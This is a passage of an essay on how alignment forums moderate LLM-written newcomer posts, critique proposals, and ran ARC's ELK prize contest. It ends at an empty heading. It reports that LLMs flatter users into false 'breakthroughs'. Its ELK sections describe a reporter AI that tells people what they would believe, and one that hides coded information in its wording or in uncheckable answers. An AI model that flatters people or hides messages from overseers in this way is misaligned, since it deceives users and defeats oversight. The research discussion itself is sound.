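At least three of the six rejections for LLM use were automatic, including that of a post by Satcha, who had built a language model wrapper with three layers of supervision that constrain one another, as in aviation safety. *Why user-side expectations may shape AI coherence more than alignment theory*, by Ethoshift, received a warning that people who develop ideas about AI through long conversations with LLMs will probably not get approval to post on that subject. The moderators suggested trying a much narrower topic. They rejected *Unlearning Alignment* as not good enough and recommended a short post with its strongest argument.

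Five of the nine posts propose building safety rules or layers of oversight into an AI system's structure so that nobody can bargain them away. *I'm 18, Failed Chemistry, and I Think I Found Something* describes the belief that such a framework would make misalignment "structurally impossible". Wentworth's 2022 list of common ideas doesn't include this one. The idea may have become popular because chatbots suggest similar ideas to everyone who asks, though nine posts are far too few to show that.

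These proposals have the same problem as Guardian in the previous section. A rule that blocks every action whose risk exceeds some limit is only as good as the method for measuring risk.

### Stricter rules in 2023

In April 2023, the LessWrong team made moderation stricter in response to newcomers who seemed to care less about the site's standards of reasoning. The team announced that users would need some karma (points earned from other users' votes) before they could vote, and that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. It also considered limiting users by default to one comment a day and one post a week.

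A moderator compared the site to a university and a first post to an admissions essay. The post should state its intended audience and main point within about three sentences, along with the best evidence for that point if possible. Long manifestos and fiction could wait until the author had shown that they could write something easier to assess. Posts about AI faced more scrutiny than others simply because there were so many of them.

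The same moderator suggested that someone could recover from a weak post about AI by reading for about 16 hours, spending about four hours trying to answer one sub-question, and writing up the result. The moderator was happy to turn away people who seemed confused and were unwilling to put in those 20 hours.

Getting a first post past moderators is partly a test of commitment, which favours people with 20 hours to spare. The test also relies on moderators being able to tell from the finished post how much work went into it, and LLMs have made that harder.

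### One minute for every 50 words

LessWrong's first policy on LLM text, from March 2025, barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users who wrote with an LLM's help had to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

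The writer Gwern had earlier suggested a similar rule in *LLM acceptable use policy*, under which a person must improve AI text before posting it, unless the point is to show what an AI wrote. LessWrong also allowed labelled AI text in a collapsed section, as long as the post made sense without it.

Some commenters asked why the moderators didn't judge each post on its quality. One moderator replied that the LLM-written posts submitted to the site were much worse on average than other posts. Even if they had been equally good, the moderator added, readers could get similar text by prompting an LLM themselves, while people's own writing was comparatively scarce. Another moderator was concerned that even a correct post can take too much of moderators' time if they have to read it carefully to find out that it's correct.

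The minute rule was hard to enforce because moderators couldn't see how long anyone had worked on a post. In practice they enforced the style rule, which amounted to a ban on LLM text. They later admitted applying it fairly consistently to new users but very inconsistently to established ones.

### Labelled blocks and the argument from testimony

The moderators announced their current policy in *New LessWrong Editor!* (2026). Authors must put LLM output in a block labelled with the model's name. LLM output includes text an LLM wrote and a person edited, and text a person wrote and an LLM substantially edited. It doesn't include a person's text that an LLM lightly edited, code, or facts and arguments that an author found with an LLM's help but put into their own words.

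The detector ignores text inside the blocks. If the rest of a post scores too high, the site now rejects the whole post, even when the author is an established user, and the moderators lowered the threshold for everyone. Newcomers can use the blocks too, but moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly LLM text.

The moderators based the policy partly on an essay arguing that LLM text is not testimony. Readers of a post want to know what its author believes and why. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, it is a bad sign if the author has to answer that an LLM wrote the sentence and they aren't so sure. LLM editing can cause the same problem by adding a qualification or changing a word without the author noticing. This argument doesn't depend on whether LLMs have beliefs, because copying another person's words would mislead readers in the same way.

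One moderator gave a different reason for caution. Authors implicitly vouch that every sentence they post is worth reading, whether or not it states their opinion, and LLMs make it easy to add sentences that nobody has judged worth reading.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rules seemed to cover his own posts. He dictates a draft, has an LLM turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. He had written several popular posts with substantial LLM help, including his guide to becoming an interpretability researcher. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a post as much as if they had written every word. A moderator replied that people, including many users with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true of their own posts.

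The moderators nevertheless told Nanda that his posts were fine. They counted his method as transcription with light editing, and all four posts he had linked scored zero on the detector. This exchange suggests that the detector and the written rule can give different results, because the rule concerns how someone produced a text and the detector measures only the finished text. An author who dictates in detail may therefore get through with a lot of LLM help, but one who gives an LLM only a few notes probably won't.

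A detector can also make more mistakes among established users than among newcomers, even if it is equally accurate for both. Suppose it catches 95% of LLM-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 600 of 1,000 newcomers' posts are LLM-written, it will flag 570 of those and four of the other 400. If only 100 of 1,000 established users' posts are LLM-written, it will flag 95 of those and nine of the other 900, so about one flag in 12 will be a mistake. These numbers are invented, but they show why established users might want a way to appeal a rejection.

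Newcomers face stricter conditions than the general policy suggests. The notice on Satcha's post ruled out any LLM editing, and the notice to Ethoshift warned against developing ideas through long conversations with an LLM. Yet a moderator explaining the 2026 policy told users, "Please talk to LLMs a bunch when writing things." The safest course for a first post is to ask an LLM for criticism and make every change by hand, as a moderator recommended to anyone doing serious writing.

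### Labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum's more permissive rule required authors to disclose substantial LLM writing at the top of a post. Some authors disclosed uses that didn't matter, such as help with research. Others admitted to LLM help but claimed to have edited the text heavily when they apparently hadn't.

On 3 July 2026 the Forum replaced these disclosures with automatic labels from a detector called Pangram, which sorts posts into four groups: no label, partly AI-written, mostly AI-written and almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label by saving a draft, and can ask moderators to change it. The moderators had found Pangram "remarkably accurate" when they used it to check disclosures, although they usually had no independent way of knowing who had written a post. They set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label.

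LessWrong keeps posts that the detector flags off its main site, while the EA Forum shows them with a label. If the flag is wrong, nobody sees the newcomer's post on LessWrong's main site, whereas on the EA Forum the label may put readers off. If the flag is right, LessWrong's readers don't see the post, but the EA Forum's readers have to notice the label and decide whether to read the post.

One daily reader of the EA Forum complained that this was wearing them out. There were perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, many by brand-new users and with long, vague titles, and the labels didn't appear on the page listing them. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance but couldn't find them among the AI posts. Another user, who worked more than 60 hours a week and wrote slowly, replied that their only choices were often to develop an idea with a chatbot or not post it. They felt increasingly alienated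 by people who condemned AI-written posts without explaining what was wrong with them. A member of the Forum's staff was reluctant to treat all AI writing as bad, because some authors had used it to turn detailed spoken notes into good posts.

### Objections to the rules

A critic of LessWrong's 2026 policy argued that it would drive away people who automate alignment research. Someone who spent weeks guiding AI agents to a good result would have to put the write-up in the same kind of block as careless LLM text. They would then have to persuade people to read it despite the label, and might publish elsewhere instead.

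A moderator answered that the policy allowed LLMs to do any amount of the research, and asked the critic to look at the list of rejected posts and say whether unmarked LLM text would improve the site. The moderator also thought that LLMs couldn't yet do useful alignment research cheaply enough, and that when they could, the research would probably come from AI companies first. Anthropic's experiments, described in the previous section, contradict the first of these two views, at least for problems with a clear score, but fit the second.

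Someone who has spent weeks on automated research can usually spend a few hours writing a short account of it in their own words. The objection is stronger for people who find writing difficult.

In the discussion of the 2025 policy, a non-native English speaker with a TOEFL score above 90 said their ideas were entirely their own but they needed an LLM to check grammar and technical terms. They thought the rule would keep out good ideas from other cultures. A moderator replied that the rule left non-native writers no worse off than before LLMs existed, and that many readers stopped reading LLM prose even when its grammar was correct. The moderator added that an exception would force moderators to investigate who qualified. Another non-native speaker disagreed with the first and suggested risking a few mistakes or asking a person to read the draft.

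The 2026 policy partly addresses this complaint by letting established users have an LLM correct their grammar. The EA Forum's guidelines go further and recommend this to non-native writers. On LessWrong, a newcomer who accepts an LLM's corrections wholesale still risks rejection, so it is safer to have the LLM list the mistakes and correct them by hand.

In 2025 the moderators also refused to make exceptions for disabilities, for similar reasons. Miller, an economics professor at Smith College who had written on LessWrong since its beginning, had come to rely on AI for writing after a stroke. In 2026 the detector rejected his article about AI and jobs, although an article he had written with AI in January had earned 156 karma.

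A moderator expressed sympathy and told Miller to put the text in an LLM block. He added a block but left the text outside it. When he tried again with ChatGPT's help, the site treated the article as already submitted, because it had no way to re-evaluate a rejected post. The rule allowed his article, but the software made it hard to comply. A newcomer with the same problem might not have known they could ask a moderator for help.

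### A self-check for apparent breakthroughs

Some newcomers could find a serious problem with their idea before posting it. In September 2025 the LessWrong user eggsyntax published a procedure for checking, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. It is for people who believe, after long conversations with an LLM, that they have made an important discovery. Common signs are that they have never published research in the field, that the LLM has praised them as well as the idea, and that the theory uses words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "quantum".

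1. **Ask a fresh model.** The author gives a written account of the idea to a strong LLM that has never discussed it with them, with memory and personalisation turned off. They decide in advance how much weight to give the answer.
2. **Test a prediction.** The author states a specific, measurable hypothesis, publicly records what it predicts, and then runs an experiment that could prove it wrong.
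3. **Write a short account.** The author describes the hypothesis as simply as possible, links to the data and the LLM's evaluation, and adds one sentence on why the result matters.

The prompt for the first step omits who wrote the document, because LLMs tend to encourage people who present work as their own. The model has to summarize the document in 200 words, then assess whether the work is scientifically valid and new and whether the mathematics is correct. It also has to consider whether this is real research or a case of someone being fooled, give probabilities for the competing explanations, and end with an email to the author.

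If the new model's answer is critical, eggsyntax warns against showing it to the LLM that helped develop the idea, since that LLM may persuade the author that the criticism is wrong. The new model may also start to flatter the author if a long conversation reveals what they want to hear.

In the second step, the student from the first section who wanted to study flattery could predict that a model would grade an argument at least 0.5 points higher, out of ten, when the user claimed to have written it. If the average difference was only 0.1, the prediction would have failed, and the student couldn't later claim that they had meant 0.1.

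When a reader asked whether the prompt worked, eggsyntax had tried it on only one real case. They then chose three rejected LessWrong posts and gave each to two models.

| Post | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 Thinking: low validity, but possibly useful as a toy model after substantial work | Gemini 2.5 Pro: not valid because of critical flaws in the mathematics |
| 2 | GPT-5 Thinking: a measured plan with explicit tests, though its choice of measures could mislead | Claude Opus 4.1: valid components, but no good reason to think that combining them would produce general intelligence |
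| 3 | Claude Opus 4.1: low to moderate validity, closer to amateur philosophy | Gemini 2.5 Pro: low validity, best described as philosophy |

eggsyntax found these answers fairly reasonable. The second post was full of jargon and hard to evaluate, but it wasn't obvious nonsense. This was a tiny test, and all three posts were ones that moderators had already rejected. A model that criticised everything would have done just as well, so a better trial would mix rejected posts with good ones and hide which was which. The prompt also mentions people who have fooled themselves, and this might make a model too harsh on a good but unusual idea.

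Readers had mixed results. One tried the prompt on a deliberately eccentric draft claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 Thinking was somewhat more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. Another reader had GPT-5 Pro compare a long text they called "AI slop" with several well-known essays, and it judged the slop the best. After further trials, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini. All these models are from 2025, so anyone using the check today would need to find out how current ones behave.

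Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected to the second step, where eggsyntax had written that an idea needs a hypothesis and an experiment to qualify as science. Steiner replied that scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, and find simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones, and that one person can propose an experiment for others to run. He worried that readers would feel the standards existed only to exclude them. He would instead ask whether they know the current state of the field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other researchers.

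eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the step. Readers who have fooled themselves would seize on any exception, and many of their theories are too vague to predict anything. That is a reasonable choice for a short warning, but it suits some alignment proposals badly. The work on ELK, for example, was mostly theoretical. A newcomer with a theoretical proposal could replace the experiment with the builder-breaker method and publish the most damaging counterexample they found.

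Another commenter pointed out that an idea can be correct and new without interesting anyone, a common fault among rejected posts. They recommended asking an LLM in which field people want the problem solved, who works on it, and what each of those people would say about the idea. They also suggested having the LLM search for earlier work to check whether the idea is new, because LLMs readily call an idea novel but tend not to report that a search found nothing. The newcomer can also link to any earlier work the search finds.

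## Giving critique that helps, and using it

Once a proposal is on a forum, readers can vote and comment on it, and on LessWrong they can review it again a year or so later.

Votes are the hardest response to interpret. A low score may mean that readers found a fatal flaw, or that they gave up after the first paragraph. LessWrong gives comments a second score for agreement, which helps a little. Under Wentworth's 2022 post about newcomers' ideas, one commenter claimed that almost anyone promising could already get funding to spend a few months learning. The comment scored 5 overall and −16 for agreement, so readers apparently thought it was worth saying but wrong. A high score doesn't mean that anyone has checked the post. One Alignment Forum contributor suggested reviewing the highest-scoring posts first, because finding flaws matters more in posts that many people already like.

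Comments give reasons, often within hours, but they come from whoever happens to be interested. An author can learn from later reviews whether an idea was useful. In one review, a reader recalled first thinking that a post about GPT models was obvious to anyone who had worked with them. The reader later decided that having a name for something they already knew had made a great difference.

### Four kinds of critique

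"This won't work" can mean several things, and each calls for a different answer.

| Critique | What the critic should supply | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is unclear | The unclear sentence and two things it could mean | Choose one meaning and rewrite the sentence |
| It is already known | A link to the earlier version and the objections to it | Explain what is different, or find a flaw in an objection |
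| It fails in a stated case | The case, and what other cases would fail the same way | Repair the proposal, narrow the claim, or show that the case can't happen |
| It works but doesn't matter | What would still be unsolved if it succeeded | Name a decision or later result that depends on it |

Critics often give a verdict without the detail an author could use. The organisers of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, tried to prevent this by telling reviewers to describe a paper's deficiencies instead of calling it weak. *An Alignment Journal* reproduces some of the reviews. One reviewer called a theorem about random neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but useful, explaining that its authors had built a new conjecture about interpretability on it.

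### Comments on the Golden Rule proposal

The newcomer who proposed an AI that follows the Golden Rule, in *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions*, also wanted to help others. They thought many people kept new ideas to themselves, assuming somebody had already rejected them.

One commenter told the newcomer to try breaking the proposal, and asked why it might be hard to code and how it might go wrong even if coded correctly. These questions led the newcomer to the flaw described earlier, that the AI would have to predict a cleverer mind. The commenter had also said that people should think for at least five minutes about why their proposals might fail. The newcomer called this good advice but found it rude to suggest they hadn't done so. The commenter said they hadn't meant to suggest that.

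Another commenter pointed out that the proposal lacked a way to give the AI the value in the first place, but added that someone who didn't understand the problem had no chance of finding a useful solution. The discussion then moved from the proposal to who was qualified to make one. A reader ignored the first point and objected to the second, arguing that great projects need abstract thinkers as well as technical ones. Someone else answered that ethicists can help with driverless cars if they study real choices, such as whether a car may break a traffic law to avoid an accident.

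Nobody described a case where the rule gives a bad result, but one is easy to imagine. Suppose a city wants to dam a river and the villagers downstream want it to keep flowing. The AI would want a more powerful agent to respect its wishes, but that doesn't tell it whose wishes to respect here. The newcomer could reply by narrowing the claim, since they had only hoped to prevent some of the worst outcomes. A critic could then ask whether the narrower claim matters while nobody knows how to give an AI the rule.

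### The dispute over early rejection

In the most popular comment under Wentworth's post, the user moridinamael worried that researchers reject ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only those guaranteed to fail. Perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work, in which case the field would be left with undeveloped ideas, each abandoned when someone noticed one way it might fail.

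This argument shows that a possible failure isn't enough reason to stop work on an idea, because every idea has one. It doesn't show that any particular abandoned idea deserved more time.

Wentworth replied that a new field always brings surprises, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice. To use invented numbers, suppose a plan faces 20 possible surprises, each with an independent 10% chance of happening. If any one of them would defeat the plan, its chance of working is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it can survive one surprise but not two, its chance rises to about 39%. Wentworth thought newcomers often answer an objection by saying that the particular failure is unlikely, without asking what other failures it represents.

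An unlikely counterexample can therefore be a good reason to reject a plan, but only if it represents a broad class, which the critic should describe. For example, "your checker would miss this one strange bug" is a weak objection to the Guardian proposal from earlier. The critic could make it strong by saying "your checker would miss any bug unlike those in its training data."

Wentworth also thought that people say nobody knows whether an idea will work even when they have plenty of evidence from similar things in ordinary life. Such evidence is harder to present than an experiment, and he believed people mistake that difficulty for uncertainty. Quintin Pope answered that reasoning correctly about these questions without experiments is nearly impossible, and that the field's reasons for dismissing ideas are often wrong.

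Pope gave a reason to dismiss ideas less confidently, though he also expected his one example, the AI rewarded for smiles, to fail. Anthropic's later experiments with automated researchers are better evidence for his view, because they made an idea on Wentworth's list look more promising than the list implied. Wentworth answered that most people should pass over unlikely ideas while one or two investigate. That is advice about how a field should divide its time, and it doesn't justify telling a newcomer that an idea is dead, especially if nobody is investigating it.

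As mentioned earlier, Radford Neal worried that newcomers who get used to accepting a mentor's objections won't notice a wrong one. Another commenter, GeneSmith, added that a researcher who has heard a plausible explanation for a discrepancy is less likely to discover the real one. Wentworth said he gave the people he mentored very little feedback on their ideas for this reason, and preferred them to look for flaws with peers, whose judgement they would question more readily. GeneSmith accepted this. The argument is a reason to be careful about who raises an objection and how, but newcomers still need to hear it.

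### Objections that nobody can test

Some researchers criticize alignment theory more broadly. One said theorists protect their ideas from being proved wrong by calling the field "pre-paradigmatic", and that many of the best-known ideas make no testable predictions until AI has begun to take off.

Another critic gave the example of a 2019 blog post that treated as a serious problem the risk that a cleaning robot might break things nobody had told it to protect. The critic thought that if someone built a robot that cleaned a room without breaking a vase, people should conclude that part of the alignment problem was solved. The critic expected many to say instead that they had never considered that part hard.

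Several people replied with evidence from the time. One researcher had repeatedly written that AI would learn what people approve of long before it became catastrophically dangerous, and that the real worries were deception and plans too clever for people to understand. The researcher also admitted expecting training on long tasks to become important sooner than it did. Another said they had originally seen the problem as writing down a goal for an AI to maximise, and that this was clearly wrong. A third found an old comment warning that methods for protecting vases might not help with superintelligent AI at all.

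So the complaint is unfair to some researchers, but showing this took a search through old posts. Critics could avoid the problem by attaching predictions to their objections. For Guardian, a critic might predict that a checker trained on three kinds of fault will miss at least half the faults of a fourth kind. If the checker then caught 90% of them, the critic would have to withdraw the objection or explain why the test was too easy.

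### Reviewing posts in depth

Shimi, Collman and Perret began *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* in 2021, reviewing posts to learn what peer review for alignment would look like. They summarised each post, identified its assumptions and judged its relevance to the field.

*Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* concerns a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what developers could do with a trillion times more computing power (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten). The reviewers thought the post mattered only if that much computing power could arrive soon. Kokotajlo replied that he neither assumed nor believed that it could. He was arguing that readers who became more confident that 12 OOMs would be enough for transformative AI should usually become more confident about smaller increases too. For example, someone whose confidence in 12 OOMs rose from 50% to 80% might raise their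 confidence in six from 20% to 32%, the same proportional increase.

One reviewer reread the post and realized they had misread "by the 10^35 mark" as "at the 10^35 mark". They still disagreed, because showing that a project is possible with 10^12 dollars doesn't show that it is possible with 10^6.

Someone in the discussion then gave a simple counterexample to keeping the same proportions. Suppose you toss two coins and score 1 if the first is heads, 2 if only the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin was heads, a score of 3 is impossible, but the chance of scoring 1 is still 50%. Keeping the proportions would wrongly raise it to 67%. Kokotajlo answered that learning this also rules out half the ways of scoring 1, and he described a model of AI progress with the same structure. He said this view made a fair amount of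 sense, but he thought current methods might succeed with much smaller increases. The review had started with a misreading, but the replies led to a specific assumption that the two sides could argue about.

Perret wrote the next review, of Abram Demski's research agenda on teaching AI to follow norms when no feedback is fully reliable. Demski's main example was learning a language. Perret objected that a language has no single correct usage to aim for, and that the post needed clearer definitions of "process", "feedback" and "learning". He also recommended moving a technical section to a separate post. Finally, he pointed out that Demski had argued that the agenda was useful but not that safety depended on it. Demski had since made that second argument elsewhere. Perret still thought the agenda described an important class of open problems. Both reviews raised specific points for the researchers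 to answer, but producing them took three people, and two examples can't show whether such reviews improve research.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares reviewed many research plans and explained why he thought most of them neglected a single difficulty, which was that he expected alignment not to keep up with the sudden jump in abilities described earlier. Applying the same objection to every plan makes the plans easier to compare, but the value of the comparison depends on how good his prediction is.

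A researcher working on ELK replied that Soares's argument didn't help them understand why he thought ELK was hard, and called the discussion "too vague to be helpful". They added that Soares could reasonably find their own hopes for ELK too vague to engage with. Another commenter also worried about the sudden jump, but thought a little cleverness in training might prevent it. Soares had shown where he disagreed with these researchers, but neither reply contained a case that could settle the disagreement.

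### Paying for critiques

AI-Plans, a website that collects alignment plans and criticisms of them, held a ten-day "critique-a-thon" in August 2023 with a $500 prize fund and accuracy as the first judging criterion. In September it offered a first prize of $400 and reported that the event had produced a list of common weaknesses in alignment plans. After one event, AI-Plans reported more than 40 critiques and 11 finalists in *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans* and asked for more judges, which suggests that qualified judges were harder to find than critics.

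Critiques at the December event were meant to cover both strengths and vulnerabilities. According to AI-Plans' *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans*, first-stage prizes went to the people who added the most critiques, not counting any that voters gave a negative score. That rule rewards ten easy objections over one that takes a week to find. Judges then read the critiques without seeing who wrote them. One entry in AI-Plans' *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques* finds that a plan for training a strong model on a weaker model's labels shares some strengths and weaknesses with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. It is unclear whether anyone revised their plan in response.

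Critics repeat one another as much as newcomers do. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries to a contest for criticism of effective altruism found dozens of new points, but most entrants repeated common ones, some dating from 2011. The judge couldn't tell whether the movement had ignored good objections or the critics hadn't read earlier criticism. The organisers planned a public tracker to find out.

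*Review AI Alignment posts* reports that LessWrong's annual review included 88 nominated alignment posts one year. Its discussion also shows why the Alignment Forum had no formal review of its own. One person doubted that detailed reviews were worth senior researchers' time, and noted that two such researchers had already spent a long time arguing about the deep disagreements behind many of the most popular posts. Another researcher expected forum reviewers to miss important details because many didn't know enough machine learning.

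### A journal for alignment

Before they founded a journal, the organisers tried formal review at ILIAD, a 2024 alignment conference with about 120 attendees. Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) reports that the first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months, which the organisers called silly. They had assigned each submitting author two papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

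For the second issue, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing a public summary, at a total cost of about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors' replies. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the public summaries, though the organisers had expected them to fight.

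The new journal planned to pay reviewers more. Under one draft scale in *An Alignment Journal*, a standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review submitted two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the summary. Paying reviewers could cause disputes about quality, and some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money.

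In 2026 the Alignment Journal, which has eight senior editors, began inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors ask whether a paper is correct, whether it improves understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it would be the most valuable thing for some alignment researcher to read now. They also want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared.

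Many newcomers' proposals would fail this test. The editors expect to reject, without review, research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution and measurements of model behaviour without a theoretical advance. The student in the first section who wanted to measure flattery would probably have to send the results elsewhere. But the journal welcomes counterexamples to claimed guarantees and attempts at formal theory that failed for a clear reason. A newcomer who can show exactly why a published method fails may therefore have a better chance than one with a new method.

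### When nobody replies

Silence is probably the most common response to a proposal. *An Alignment Journal* describes feedback on alignment forums as extremely uneven, with little deep expert review except for the most popular work. When Shimi and his colleagues asked for posts to review, many people suggested their own, and one established contributor offered a post that had never received any feedback.

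An author can't tell whether silence means that readers found the post wrong, obvious or too long. One rejected LessWrong newcomer recalled being told that a post about measuring alignment was too simple and then, after adding detail, that it was too complicated. A moderator declined to read it closely enough to judge the idea. Eventually, a reader on the EA Forum said that the thoughts seemed scattered and the post was very hard to follow. The newcomer thanked the reader, agreed that the paragraphs were poorly ordered and said they could fix that.

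Newcomers can find a reader more easily for a specific question than for a whole theory. A researcher has a reason to answer a message that describes, in a few sentences, a possible counterexample to their latest paper. Authors can also say what sort of critique they want. One Alignment Forum contributor wanted people to be able to share half-formed ideas without harsh criticism, and to invite readers to attack an idea once they felt confident in it. In one EA Forum thread, which drew 28 answers, people could describe posts they were thinking of writing and learn which ones others would like to read.

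An LLM can be a first reader, but authors should check its objections. *Grant Proposal*, a plan for testing AI reviewers, reports early results from 55 non-alignment papers, each evaluated by at least two people. GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings correlated with the human ratings at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The AI reviews caught some of the problems people had found, missed others and raised many more that someone would have to check. An AI also compared the two sets of problems, so the evidence on missed problems is very weak.

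### Answering critics

Before defending a proposal, an author should find out which of the four critiques a reader is making. If the reader has misunderstood, the author can name the assumption they didn't make, as Kokotajlo did. The author can then correct the post, because other readers may have misunderstood it without commenting.

If a reader says the idea is already known, the author should read the earlier version before arguing that theirs is different. When a reader describes a failure, the author can restate it and ask what else would fail in the same way. They can then repair or narrow the proposal and say which they have done. They don't have to accept an objection just because the critic is experienced. If they can't answer an objection but aren't convinced by it, they can add it to the post as an open problem and say what evidence would settle it.

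Wentworth thought it was much easier to look for flaws in a plan if you weren't too attached to it, and that having a second or third idea helped. When someone asked what a planned shared house for new alignment researchers should learn from his post, he suggested watching how often residents changed projects or ideas. He thought this was a pretty good measure of progress as long as they changed because their understanding of the problem had changed. He warned that the measure would stop working if residents started changing projects to improve their score.

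## Running a prize contest for outside proposals

In a prize contest, an organiser invites proposals from anyone and pays only for the good ones. The best documented in alignment is the Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) contest, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in January and February 2022. Entrants had to propose a way to train a reporter, the part of an AI system that answers questions, so that its answers describe what is actually happening in a vault rather than what a person watching the vault on video would believe.

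### The rule

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid everyone whose entry met its standard, whereas most contests rank their entries. An entry didn't have to solve the problem, but it had to survive every counterexample published so far, so that anyone trying to defeat it would need to assume something new about the world. ARC offered $5,000 for meeting the standard and up to $50,000 for a promising idea that its researchers hadn't considered. Promising ideas that they had considered could earn an amount in between, because ARC ran the contest partly to help people understand the problem.

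A proposal sent in February might face a harder test than the same proposal sent in early January. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entrants then had to address. Entrants could email a rough outline first, and if ARC had time it would reply with a short verdict, ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify."

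ARC also paid $11,000 to four people for proposals they had made before the contest opened. One of the four wrote on LessWrong that they would have been only half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. They suggested dividing the prize by Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds half the chance of the idea when joining second and nothing when joining first, so Viteri's average share is a quarter. The winner believed that ARC had paid Viteri this share.

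### What ARC got for its money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries from before 14 January separately. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes to eight people, although it lists only seven paid winners. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the whole contest drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. These figures almost certainly include the early round, because they cover January and because five of the seven early winners appear again among the credited entrants. Adding the early round's figures to them would therefore count the early entries twice.

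About 16% of the entries won a prize, or 28% including honourable mentions. ARC spent about $1,390 per entry, not counting its researchers' time. The average full prize was about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

These figures leave out the entrants' time. Suppose the average entry took 25 hours, about as long as it took the entrant mentioned earlier who had never written machine-learning code. Entrants would then have spent about 4,900 hours in total, for which ARC paid roughly $56 an hour. About 3,500 of those hours would have gone into the 141 entries that won nothing. One unsuccessful entrant reported trying many ideas that seemed to lead nowhere, but learning a few basics of modern machine learning.

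### Making the reporter useful to a second AI

The largest family of prize-winning entries started from a difference between the two reporters. When a thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture, the direct translator's answers change but the human simulator's don't.

Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a bad reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, so its answers would vary a great deal without being true. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries received only honourable mentions.

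Other entrants wanted the variation to be useful. In the most common version, a second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal state, and training rewards the reporter when the guess is good. Randomly chosen stories should help much less, because a second AI with limited computing power would struggle to infer the predictor's state from them.

The next counterexample was that the reporter could hide information in its wording. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the vault contains the diamond" mean the same thing to a person, but the reporter could use the choice between them to pass one bit to a second AI. If each answer had four possible wordings, 500 answers could carry 1,000 bits. The reporter could tell people what they would have believed anyway and still be very useful to the second AI. ARC thought such channels were almost always available, and gave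 only honourable mentions to entries that failed this way.

The better entries restricted the wording of answers, for instance by allowing only a few, and required the answers to be consistent with one another. If a reporter's answer is that the thief came through the roof, it can't also answer that the roof is undamaged. These rules make it much harder for the reporter to invent each answer separately.

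The reporter could still hide information in answers that nobody can check. If someone asks what is happening on the far side of the Moon, it can give any answer without contradicting its answers about the vault. Invented answers can carry more information than true ones. If the true answer to a type of question is "no" 90% of the time, an honest answer carries about 0.47 bits on average, while a freely chosen yes or no can carry a full bit.

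The builder can ban questions about the Moon, but the same problem arises inside the vault. When someone may have tampered with the camera, the video doesn't establish whether they did, who it was or how they did it. The reporter could choose among several consistent stories and use the choice as a code, so it might answer falsely on the question the owner cares about most.

ARC's researchers weren't sure that an AI could do this efficiently while keeping its story consistent. They had to assume it could, and they considered that a substantial extra assumption, so they awarded these entries prizes. An entry could fail and still win $5,000 if it forced the breaker to assume more.

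### The other prize-winning families

ARC described six more families, each with the counterexample that defeated it.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers when the world barely changes. If thieves put up a fake screen faster each time, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses the movement. | The predictor may store the world as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change to the text but a large change to the facts. |
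| Penalise reporters that use many parts of the predictor. | It may take fewer parts to work out what people will believe than what is true. |
| Compress the predictor's state so that it can answer questions but can't reveal what people will believe. | The best compression may itself come from simulating what people would believe. |
| Alter the predictor until the reporter changes one answer, rerun it, and ask people whether the other answers still make sense. | The reporter may detect the alteration and simulate a person's answers about the altered world. |
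| Train a series of reporters on gradually stronger predictors, so that staying honest takes only small updates. | The predictor may develop a new way of predicting, for which adding a simulator is easier than adding a translator. |
| Let the predictor pass work to an AI that reasons like a person, which should help most if it receives a true description. | The predictor may describe an invented world containing a computer that runs whatever calculation it needs. |

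These counterexamples aren't equally strong. ARC said it was unclear whether the one against compression was computationally feasible, and thought compression seemed to make a bad reporter's job harder. By contrast, many entrants suggested AI assistants or additional sensors, ideas ARC had largely dealt with before the contest.

### Why so many entries were alike

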